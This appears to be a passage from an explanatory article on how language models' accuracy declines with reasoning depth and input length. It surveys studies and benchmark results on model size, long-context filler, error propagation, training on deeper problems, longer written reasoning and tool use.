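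The number of operations is a looser measure than depth, since some operations don't depend on one another. For each length of text, Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of operations and used the area under the curve as the score. The table shows that score divided by 100, which is roughly the number of operations at which accuracy drops to half.

| Model | No added text | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share kept at 32,000 |
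|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 29% |

The larger model of each family did better at every length, but a tenfold increase in parameters did not make the models much less sensitive to added text. As the text grew, the two Qwen models lost the same share of their ability, and the larger Llama kept only slightly more than the smaller one. Most of the loss came with the first 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what these models accept.

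DeepSeek-V3's results show that the best model on short problems may not be the best on long ones. Without added text, it scored well above every other model in the table, but at 32,000 tokens it fell behind Llama 3.1 70B, which has about a tenth as many parameters. Reasoning models scored even higher on problems without added text, with DeepSeek-R1 reaching 85 in the table's unit, but Zhou and colleagues found them too slow or expensive to run on the long versions.

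These results also suggest that filler makes a slip more likely at each operation. Adding it moves the point at which the larger Qwen model fails from about 22 operations to fewer than 6. If filler lowered accuracy by the same number of points however many operations a problem had, the model could still solve many of the problems with fifteen or twenty operations. Assuming a constant slip rate, the shift corresponds to about four times as many slips per operation, though this figure is rough because the measured curves do not follow a constant rate. An increase in slips per operation fits the task, since every operation requires the model to pick the right quantity out of many similar ones.

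### Why extra text hurts

One proposed cause is diluted attention. For each token, a transformer's attention mechanism assigns weights to the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. In a longer input, the few tokens that matter may therefore receive a smaller share. *Found in the Middle* (2024) gives direct evidence that misplaced attention does harm. A model with 7 billion parameters tended to base its answers on the first document even when a later one contained the answer. Correcting the attention weights for this bias enabled it to use documents in the middle. The losses with blank spaces before the facts are also consistent with diluted attention.

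Dilution cannot explain the loss of accuracy with masked text, because the model gives no weight to the masked filler. The remaining explanation is the unusual distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that traces such failures to training, in which some positions and distances are much rarer than others. Training would then have included few examples that connect a question to facts 30,000 tokens away. If so, developers could reduce the weakness by training on more long examples, without adding parameters.

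A third cause is distraction by similar text. When Zhou and colleagues filled 8,000 tokens with sentences such as "The sky is blue", Llama 3.1 70B did better if a program selected the relevant passages and gave it only those, so even obviously irrelevant text lowered accuracy somewhat. When the filler came from the generator itself and resembled the relevant text, the program could no longer pick out the relevant passages, and Llama did better with the full text.

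The newest proposed explanation is that models write less reasoning before they answer when the input contains more text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave recent reasoning models olympiad mathematics problems, either alone or with other material in the input. The extra material shortened their written reasoning on the same problems by up to 74% on average. Scores fell by 12% for Qwen3.5-27B, 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 9% for both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The shorter reasoning may have caused the lower scores, or the added text may have caused both separately. Kimi K2 has about eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but lost just as much, so this comparison gives no sign that size protects against the problem, though the two models come from different developers.

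### Frontier models at up to a million tokens

Developers now report results on inputs far longer than those in the controlled experiments. In MRCR, a test that OpenAI uses, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, eight in the hardest version, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. This takes careful searching and some counting but little reasoning. GraphWalks fills the input with the links of a network. For "parents" questions, the model has to list the points that link directly to a given point. For breadth-first search (BFS) questions, it has to follow links outwards from a starting point, one round after another. GraphWalks scores combine the share of correct points that the model finds with the share of its listed points that are correct.

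OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives MRCR scores for two generations of the company's models. The website Agentpedia reports GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. According to another summary of the card, by jc-aiwiki, the Mythos 5 results are averages of five trials at the highest reasoning effort.

| Model and test | Shorter input | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR | 91.5 (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000 to 1 million) |
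| GPT-6 Astra, MRCR | 100.0 (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GraphWalks BFS | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks BFS | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

Astra has nearly eliminated the decline on MRCR. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's continuing challenges. On GraphWalks, the newer Claude model is better than the older one at both lengths, but its accuracy is about as sensitive to length. For both models, the shortfall from a perfect score is 2.3 times as large at a million tokens as at 256,000. Longer GraphWalks inputs also contain a larger network, so length may not be the only cause.

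At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents questions and 79.4 on BFS. The input is equally long in both cases, so most of the shortfall on BFS must come from having to follow links repeatedly and keep track of the results.

OpenAI's earlier models did very well at this kind of search on shorter inputs. AI Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 93% on breadth-first search (BFS) questions below 128,000 tokens, up from 77% for o3 a year before. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored only 45% above that length, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*. The 93% and 45% scores come from different models and possibly different settings, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

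Scores for different input lengths aren't always directly comparable, even for a single model. Google, for instance, has published a cumulative MRCR score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens next to a score for inputs of exactly a million. The first score includes shorter, easier inputs, so the difference exaggerates how much accuracy falls between 128,000 and a million tokens.

A high MRCR score is also weak evidence of how well a model does harder work on long documents. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 81% on a separate test of long-context reasoning. Without a score for the same questions on short text, we cannot tell how many of the errors come from length.

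Length is still a separate source of decline in some 2026 models. *Reasoning Shift* kept its olympiad problems the same while changing the surrounding material, and four open models on ProloNg became worse at finding a single fact in only 2,600 tokens of rules. In the strongest models, simple lookup now works on inputs of a million tokens, and length matters mainly when a model must find many facts and use each result in the next step. It is still unclear how input length and reasoning depth combine to affect those models. GSM-Infinite could measure this, but its published long-text results only cover models up to early 2025.

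## Model families: what more parameters buy

Researchers can come closest to isolating the effect of parameter count by comparing models of different sizes within one family. With few exceptions, the larger models stay accurate on longer problems than the smaller ones do. The gain varies widely between tasks, and at least one weakness does not shrink with size.

### How far each doubling moves the curve

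*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compares five reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all five by distillation, training smaller existing models to imitate its 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

The models had to add up a list of whole numbers between 0 and 100, decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested, decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. A simple procedure solves each of these four tasks at any length. The researchers used twelve lengths from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random problems at each, and let the models write up to 75,000 tokens per answer.

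For each model and task, they fitted a curve in which accuracy falls exponentially from a starting value to a floor:

accuracy(*n*) = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−*n*/*ν*)

Here *n* is the number of items, and *ν* is the decay scale, the number of items over which the gap between accuracy and its floor shrinks to 37% of its size. If accuracy starts at 100% and the floor is zero, the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ, with a slip rate of about 1/*ν* per item. The last two columns below apply that simplification to the measured decay scales for addition.

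| Parameters | Decay scale | Slip rate per number | Longest list at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26 | 3.7% | 18 |
| 7B | 67 | 1.5% | 46 |
| 14B | 131 | 0.8% | 91 |
| 32B | 212 | 0.5% | 147 |
| 70B | 364 | 0.3% | 252 |

The decay scale grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 1.61. Doubling the decay scale requires 2.7 times the parameters, and increasing it tenfold requires about 28 times. The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85, so a tenfold increase could require anywhere from 15 to 77 times the parameters.

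Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, because each additional billion parameters adds less than the one before. The returns do not diminish per doubling, since every doubling adds 61%, which is about 16 numbers for the smallest model and more than 220 for the largest. The same power law can therefore support pessimism because of what a model costs, or optimism if that cost is expected to keep falling.

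The length of correct answers varied irregularly from model to model, with no clear trend by size, so larger models neither succeeded by writing more nor gave consistently shorter answers. Correct answers did grow with the length of the problem, though less than proportionally. Because computation per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, an answer of the same length takes almost 50 times as much computation from the 70-billion-parameter model as from the smallest.

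Four of the five models started as Qwen models from Alibaba and the largest as a Llama model from Meta, so the last step in the table changes the base model as well as the size. This seems to matter little on addition. Among the Qwen-based models, the decay scale grew eightfold as parameters grew 21-fold, from 1.5 to 32 billion, which gives an exponent of 0.68.

Accuracy falls as lists get longer for all of these models. By the simplified formula, even the largest model adds with 99% reliability only on lists of up to three or four numbers. Reaching that reliability on a list of 100 would require a decay scale of about 10,000. If the trend held, that would take a model with more than 8 trillion parameters, but nobody has tested the trend anywhere near that size.

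### Tasks with smaller or uncertain gains

Bracket and even-or-odd questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A fit that assumes the same accuracy floor for all five models again gives an exponent of 0.69 on both tasks. But that assumption fails on brackets, where the small models often gave no answer to long problems and their accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the large models' accuracy fell to about 50%.

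Giving each model its own floor makes the fit predict the results on both tasks much better. At the recommended setting for output randomness, this lowers the exponent to 0.07 for brackets and 0.25 for even-or-odd questions, and both 95% intervals include zero. The decay scale for brackets is then 27 for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. So most of the apparent gain on long strings came from the larger models giving an answer more often, since half of those answers were right by luck. At the two other settings, the exponents are between 0.26 and 0.34. Five models are too few to distinguish a modest gain from no gain.

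The lookup task gives an exponent of 0.52, but the models do not rank by size. The 14-billion-parameter model had a decay scale of 615, while the 32-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen, had one of 287. Doubling a model's size evidently does not guarantee an improvement on a given task.

The exponents for school mathematics are also at the lower end of the range. For the GSM-Infinite problems without added text, the scores given earlier for the smaller and larger models imply exponents of about 0.45 for Qwen2.5 and 0.42 for Llama 3.1. At those rates, solving problems with ten times as many operations would take roughly 160 to 240 times as many parameters. Each exponent is estimated from only two models.

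### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

In all these tasks, a model has to know a method as well as carry it out. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to know a method. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. Because the prompts provide the knowledge and the plan, the model can go wrong only in execution. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, at first without letting them write out their reasoning.

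All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns. This is unusually clean evidence in favour of scale, because the larger models had no advantage in knowledge and almost none on a single turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Reaching that point by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5%, so the model's accuracy must have dropped soon after its near-perfect start.

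The models were nearly perfect at the individual operations, looking up a number and adding two numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy slowly declined when they received numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

This decline could come from the length of the conversation alone, or from the model's earlier mistakes leading to more mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

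With a flawless history, larger models did better at turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3, were almost perfect, so at this length scale had largely removed the loss that comes from longer text. With errors in the history, accuracy fell at every size, including in Kimi K2, the largest of the three, and it fell further the more errors there were. Sinha and colleagues found that this self-conditioning effect did not weaken with size and, if anything, grew. They suggest this is because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text before them, which larger models do better, and a likely continuation of a run of wrong totals is another wrong total.

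Written reasoning helped only when models had been trained for it. Gemma 3 models that were told to think step by step still did worse after a history of errors. The Qwen3 models had been trained to reason before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Their accuracy may also have held up because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and because they did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

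Size still helped once the models reasoned in writing. When each turn contained ten words instead of one, the larger models again lasted more turns. More parameters therefore seem to lower the ordinary error rate, while trained reasoning seems to stop earlier errors from raising it.

The dictionary task is artificial, and its scoring gives no credit to a model that notices a mistake and corrects it later. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks in which models act as agents, for example by shopping on a website. They judged by hand that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though it's often unclear in such tasks which step was wrong.

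### Recovering from one mistake

Theory doesn't settle how a model's rate of recovery from mistakes changes with size. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) measured something close to this by giving 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem, altered, and letting them finish it. In one problem, the altered text contained the error 42 + 14 = 54 buttons, and GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the wrong figure, recomputed it and answered correctly.

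Three Mistral models show the effect of size most clearly. A planted miscalculation lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model from 80% with an unaltered beginning to 22%, that of the 8-billion model from 98% to 69%, and that of the 675-billion model from 97% to 89%. The models therefore kept 28%, 70% and 92% of their accuracy, respectively.

The study also tested four other alterations. For each, the table shows the average loss of accuracy across all 13 models and how much the share of accuracy kept rises with each tenfold increase in parameters.

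| Alteration | Average loss (points) | Increase in share kept per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 18 | 0.19 |
| Changed units, such as seconds for minutes | 9 | 0.07 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 3 | 0.03 |
| Missing steps | 2 | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | below 1 | 0.01 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret the differences between the rows as a sign that scale protects against some kinds of corruption and not others. That is right for miscalculations, but a simpler explanation for the small effects lower in the table is that even the small models lost little accuracy there, so there was little for size to improve. The result for units is hard to interpret because many of the questions don't specify the unit for the answer. The slopes also depend on the sizes of five commercial models, which the researchers had to guess, though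 the comparison between the Mistral models doesn't depend on those guesses.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, planted errors too and seems at first to report the opposite. The task has four boxes, each holding one letter, and a list of 2 to 24 swaps. After each swap, the model writes a line giving the contents of all four boxes. Xin replaced one of these lines with a possible but incorrect arrangement and checked whether the model continued from it or returned to the correct one.

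Larger models followed the false line more often. The table gives results for the fully trained Qwen3 models, with long written reasoning switched off so that they wrote only the required lines.

| Parameters | 24 swaps solved, no planted error (%) | Answer follows the planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3 | 18 |
| 1.7B | 45 | 85 |
| 4B | 85 | 91 |
| 8B | 69 | 94 |
| 14B | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same trend. Small models mostly deviated from the false line because they lost track of the boxes; across the models with a full breakdown, at most 6% of answers returned to the truth. But skill at the task does not fully explain the trend. Xin also counted only the problems where the model's own unaltered steps had been right up to that point, and among models that tracked the boxes reasonably well, the larger ones still followed the planted error more often.

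The two results are compatible because recovery requires different work in each case. In a school problem, the model can still see the sum 42 + 14, so it can recheck it and correct the error in one step. A false arrangement of boxes looks as valid as a true one, so the model would have to redo every swap from the beginning to detect the error. Xin makes this argument, which implies that larger models recover more often from errors that contradict something nearby, but that models of every size tested still fail after an intermediate result is corrupted.

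When a model works through a chain of age comparisons, it may detect that it misread a statement when it processes that statement again. But if it mistakenly writes "A is older than K" and then works only from that sentence, it will not detect the error.

Of all these experiments, the box task also shows the largest benefit from scale. The 14-billion-parameter model was essentially perfect at every length up to 24 swaps, failing only one problem out of 300. If its slip rate was constant, it slipped on about 0.01% of swaps, compared with 3.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A rate based on one failure is uncertain, but the improvement is at least fortyfold for about eight times the parameters. On addition, the same increase in parameters cut the slip rate only to about a quarter. The box prompt may explain part of the difference, because it showed the exact form in which to write each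 step.

(The weak result for the 8-billion model may be an accident of hardware. Xin ran everything on one small processor and had to compress the larger models to fit. The same compression lowered the 4-billion model's score on 24 swaps from 85% to 68%.)

Without written steps, none of these models could handle even four swaps. The models that tracked the boxes well with written steps averaged 4.1% without them on four or more swaps, which is what guessing among the 24 arrangements would give. Size helped only on two swaps, where it raised the accuracy of the fully trained Qwen3 models from 9% to 58%. The 14-billion-parameter model's near-perfect curve therefore depends on both its size and its written steps.

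### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

A model that fails on a long chain may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one at each attempt. Suppose someone asks thirty times whether the first person in a chain is older than the fortieth. A model that always says "no" has a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. A model that says "yes" half the time has an inconsistent one, called variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several models this way, using

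error = bias² + variance,

and called the share of variance in the total error-incoherence. They usually took at least thirty answers to each question, on tests that included university-level science, general knowledge and the repair of software.

The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also divided the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were clearly more inconsistent, although their accuracy was about the same.

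In the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. The share of those errors due to inconsistency shrank with size on easy questions and stayed level or grew on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. This share can grow even when inconsistency falls in absolute terms. If a small model's error of 20 points is 10 of bias and 10 of variance, and a large model's error of 8 points is 3 of bias and 5 of variance, the large model has less of both. But its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is higher, at 63% instead of 50%.

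The same pattern appeared in small transformers trained to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance. On average, the larger ones came close to the right point, but individual runs still strayed from it.

Random slips that accumulate along a chain of reasoning would produce this kind of error, and scale reduces these slips but does not eliminate them. However, the study did not investigate the mechanism, and it measured the difficulty of real questions by the length of a model's reasoning, which is only loosely related to depth.

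### A puzzle benchmark that size did not solve

The claim that parameters alone cannot make reasoning robust is based in large part on *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. The solver has to fill in the whole grid from clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric". With *N* houses and *M* attributes, there are (*N*!)ᴹ ways to fill the grid, from 4 for the smallest grids to more than 10¹⁷ for the largest. Many of the larger puzzles can't be solved by deducing one step after another from the clues. The solver has to assume something, find a contradiction and go back, so these puzzles test search as well as depth.

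Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the largest Llama model in the test, solved 32.6% of the puzzles. It solved 22.5% of the medium-sized grids, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, solved 81.0% and 78.7% of the puzzles. Lin and colleagues called the decline on larger grids a "curse of complexity" and concluded that bigger models would not overcome it. They saw more promise in training models to reason at length.

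Later scores support the second half of that conclusion and exceed the apparent ceiling. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* lists 97.3% for a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. If that score counts whole puzzles, as the original did, the model failed at most 27 of the 1,000. Even if all of those failures were among the 200 puzzles with the largest grids, it solved at least 86% of that group. A Qwen3 model of the same size that does not use long reasoning scored 95.0%.

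Both have little more than half the parameters of the Llama model that solved a third of the puzzles, and they use only about 22 billion of them for each token. The main change between 2024 and these models was in how developers train them. The puzzles were also public by then, and similar ones are easy to generate for training, so the newer scores may partly reflect practice on this type of problem. In either case, the improvement came from something other than more parameters, which had barely moved the curve.

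### What family comparisons leave out

Most of the family comparisons above stop at or below about 70 billion parameters. Some Chinese developers publish the sizes of much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 line has a trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview has 2.4 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had to assign these models 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters, depending on whether they seemed small, medium or large, and they say they can't vouch for the figures. Nobody outside these companies can place GPT-5.5 or a Claude model on a curve of accuracy against size.

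Even published parameter counts can be misleading, because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. The Qwen3 models with 235 billion parameters, for example, use 22 billion per token. Any fitted exponent depends on which count is used, and no theory establishes which one matters for long chains.

How much parameters help also depends on the model family. In Xin's box task, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters solved 45% of the problems with 24 swaps, about as many as Llama 3.1, which solved 42% with 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 solved 30% with 4 billion. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, raised the Qwen3 model's score from 3% to 45%. If a new model is also larger than an old one, comparing the two will make such gains look like effects of scale.

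Few experiments vary only training computation, the other part of scale. Larger models in a family also use more of it, because processing each token of training text takes more computation in a larger model. Xin tried to separate model size from training computation with OLMo 2, an open family whose developers published copies saved during training. A 1-billion-parameter model tracked the boxes correctly less than 2% of the time after training on 0.3 trillion tokens, and its accuracy was still below 2% after 3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model stayed near 3% until its final version reached 20%, but that version had also gone through a stage of training rich in mathematics. More of the same text did not measurably improve accuracy in models this weak, but it might have a different effect on stronger ones.

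The best commercial models handle far longer lists than the family curves cover. Sinha and colleagues gave models a version of their dictionary task that presents all the words at once and allows written reasoning, and searched for the longest list each model could add up at least 80% of the time. That was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's slip rate was constant, its decay scale was close to 10,000. On the trend for the distilled models, that would take about 8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size, so it could be that large or a smaller model trained differently.

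## Changing the curve by other means: training, written reasoning, tools and checking

A model can get better at long chains of reasoning without getting bigger. Its developer can train it on deeper problems or let it write more before it answers. A user can give it a program to run, or build a system around it that splits the work into steps and catches mistakes. Some of these changes have moved the bend in the accuracy curve much further than a tenfold increase in parameters does, but each works only under certain conditions.

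### Training on deeper problems

Wang and colleagues built ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems, to measure how much training proofs of a given depth require. Each problem lists facts and rules about people, in invented words, and offers four conclusions, exactly one of which follows. For each of the other three, the generator builds a complete proof and then removes or reverses one statement in it, so a solver can't dismiss a conclusion without searching for its proof. The researchers varied proof depth and the richness of the logic separately.

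They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with its long reasoning mode switched off, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. For each depth *D*, they counted the training steps *T* that the model needed to solve 90% of new problems with depths from 1 to *D*. The counts follow a power law, *T* ∝ *D*^γ. Each row of the table adds one kind of rule to those in the rows above, and the last two columns are calculated from the exponent γ.

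| Rules added | Exponent γ | Training for twice the depth | Training for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 11 times |
| "And" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 47 times |
| "Not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 59 times |
| "Or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 130 times |
| "Anyone who" | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 400 times |

With plain if–then rules, as in a chain of ages, each extra link requires about the same amount of training. With the richest logic, the training required rises steeply with depth, though more slowly than an exponential. The last column's figure for that logic is an extrapolation, because the deepest training problems had depth 14. Using Qwen3-8B, which has twice the parameters, lowered the steepest exponent only from 2.60 to 2.53. Starting with shallow problems and deepening them as the model improved lowered it to 2.30.

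The trained models' accuracy still falls as problems get deeper. Models trained on the richest logic up to depth 12 or 14 dropped to chance level at about three times their training depth. Training therefore shifted the drop in accuracy to deeper problems, roughly in proportion to the depth of the training problems.

At depth 28, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on this kind of problem still answered 40% of the problems correctly. Of the six large models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which were new to the task, only Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, did as well. Guessing among four conclusions scores 25%, so a model that scores 40% has worked out only 20% of the problems and guessed the rest. The large models were also tested on just 30 problems at each depth, and guessing alone would score 40% or more on a set that small about one time in twenty. The comparison shows that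 training can make up for a hundredfold difference in parameters on one task, at a depth where both models are close to failing.

Some of the gain carried over to other tasks. After training on the richest logic, the model's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic rose from 65% to 75% after training up to depth 8. Extra training steps use more computation, which is part of scale, but computation alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers ran the same training with random rewards, the benchmark average did not improve. About 100 steps of training on if–then rules added 2.3 points to the average, while the same amount of training on the richest logic added 6.3. The training method also mattered. A copy of the model trained to imitate perfect proofs solved 97% of new ScaleLogic problems,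 but its average on the eight benchmarks fell to 24%.

Rewarding correct answers also made the model write more. Its average answer grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens in the training run up to depth 8, so part of the gain comes from the extra computation used while answering. Accuracy rose on other tasks too, but none of the eight benchmarks varies depth, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the training moved the bend in any other task's curve.

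They did check the reasoning itself. In 1,768 correct answers from the same model, 94.6% of the statements followed from the premises. Each answer had about 50 statements, so a typical correct answer contained nearly three that did not follow. A model choosing among four conclusions can evidently make some false statements and still pick the right one, which the formula *p*ⁿ does not allow for.

### When writing more helps and when it hurts

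Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, so letting a model write more is not a reliable way to improve its answers to deep problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which leading models of mid-2025 did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then up to five irrelevant sentences, for instance about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without reasoning and 85% to 90% of the time after long reasoning. The task has almost no depth, so distraction must explain the errors.

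The researchers varied the amount of reasoning they asked for in the prompt, and they also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distracting sentences in the question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest, but it showed no such fall when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The comparison of short and long answers can't show whether longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. Asking for more reasoning is closer to a true experiment, and Claude's accuracy fell under that method too.

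The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is weaker for deduction. On logic-grid puzzles of up to eight rows and eight columns, all three models that the paper examines closely were less accurate in the longest of five answers than in the shortest. But when the prompt asked for more reasoning, Claude's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, and OpenAI's o3 improved on the largest grids. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy.

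Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, made small reasoning models continue whenever the models tried to stop, so that they reconsidered their answers repeatedly. Accuracy first rose and then fell. When the researchers hid most of the earlier attempts, leaving only the question, the first line of thought and the shortest later one, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of lengths. The models still wrote just as many attempts, so the harm seems to come from having a long record of failed ones in view, much as in self-conditioning. The test covered only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training can have a similar effect. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), audio models benefited from longer reasoning after training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer.

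In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge whether statements of logic are true. One copy of each model learned to write a proof before giving its verdict, and another learned to give the verdict at once. Both copies were trained on statements with shorter proofs, then tested on deeper problems, whose proofs were longer. Writing a proof generally helped when the statements were varied, but hurt when they were all alike and the proofs were long. The largest loss was on statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored up to 50 points higher without writing a proof.

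This need not contradict the theorems that written steps let a transformer carry out longer serial computations, because those theorems describe what a transformer can do with ideal parameters, while this experiment tests what it learns from examples. Tong and colleagues also define "depth" differently, counting every step of one fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. A pigeonhole proof can be enormously long even though the verdict depends on a pattern that a model might recognise in a few operations. A model that answers at once can learn that pattern, but one that writes the proof has to complete the whole search, and many of the proof-writing model's failures on deep problems were answers that never ended.

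To study the effect in a simpler setting, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a task much like the chains of ages. It had to learn several separate chains of symbols and say whether one symbol leads to another, including pairs further apart than any in training. As the number of chains grew, the version that answered directly became less accurate on these new pairs, while the version that first wrote out a chain stayed accurate. With longer chains, the version that answered directly did better. Doubling the transformer's width doubled the chain length it could learn when it answered directly, but raised it by only about 40% when it wrote the chain out. Writing out the chain adds text, so each token carries less of the information that decides the answer.

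The Kempner Institute's November summary of the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), describes this as direct answers beating "reasoning models", but those models had only learned to imitate fixed proofs. Wang and colleagues' model, which also imitated proofs, did badly outside its own task. Commercial reasoning models, by contrast, learn from rewards which steps to write and when to stop. The result therefore raises doubts about one way of teaching written reasoning, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-5.5 or Claude handles long deductions.

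### Handing the steps to a tool

A tool can carry out all the steps for the model. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked twelve models to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed, which ranged from 1 to 60. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with a tool.

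The tool was a program that finds an exact solution, so the model only had to state the problem and copy out the result. Mistakes in formatting and copying caused the remaining failures, and smaller models made more of them. Even with the tool, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 82% as problems got deeper. The experiment shows how much an ideal tool can help, but not what happens when a model has to choose among imperfect tools or write its own.

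Without the tool, accuracy fell to 50% at depth 19 for Qwen2.5 7B, depth 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, and depth 28 for both the 72B Qwen and 70B Llama models from the same families. Guo and colleagues note that a power law fits these four models well, with depth growing as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.16. At that rate, doubling the depth would take about 76 times as many parameters, whereas doubling the decay scale on Laber and colleagues' addition task took 2.7 times as many. Four models are too few to determine the exponent precisely, but the gain from size on this task is clearly small.

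GPT-4o's accuracy also falls faster than a constant slip rate would predict. It solved 78% of problems at depth 10, which at a constant rate would mean 47% at depth 30, but it solved only 34%. Guo and colleagues fit a curve in which the slip rate starts at 2% and rises by about a tenth of a percentage point with every swap.

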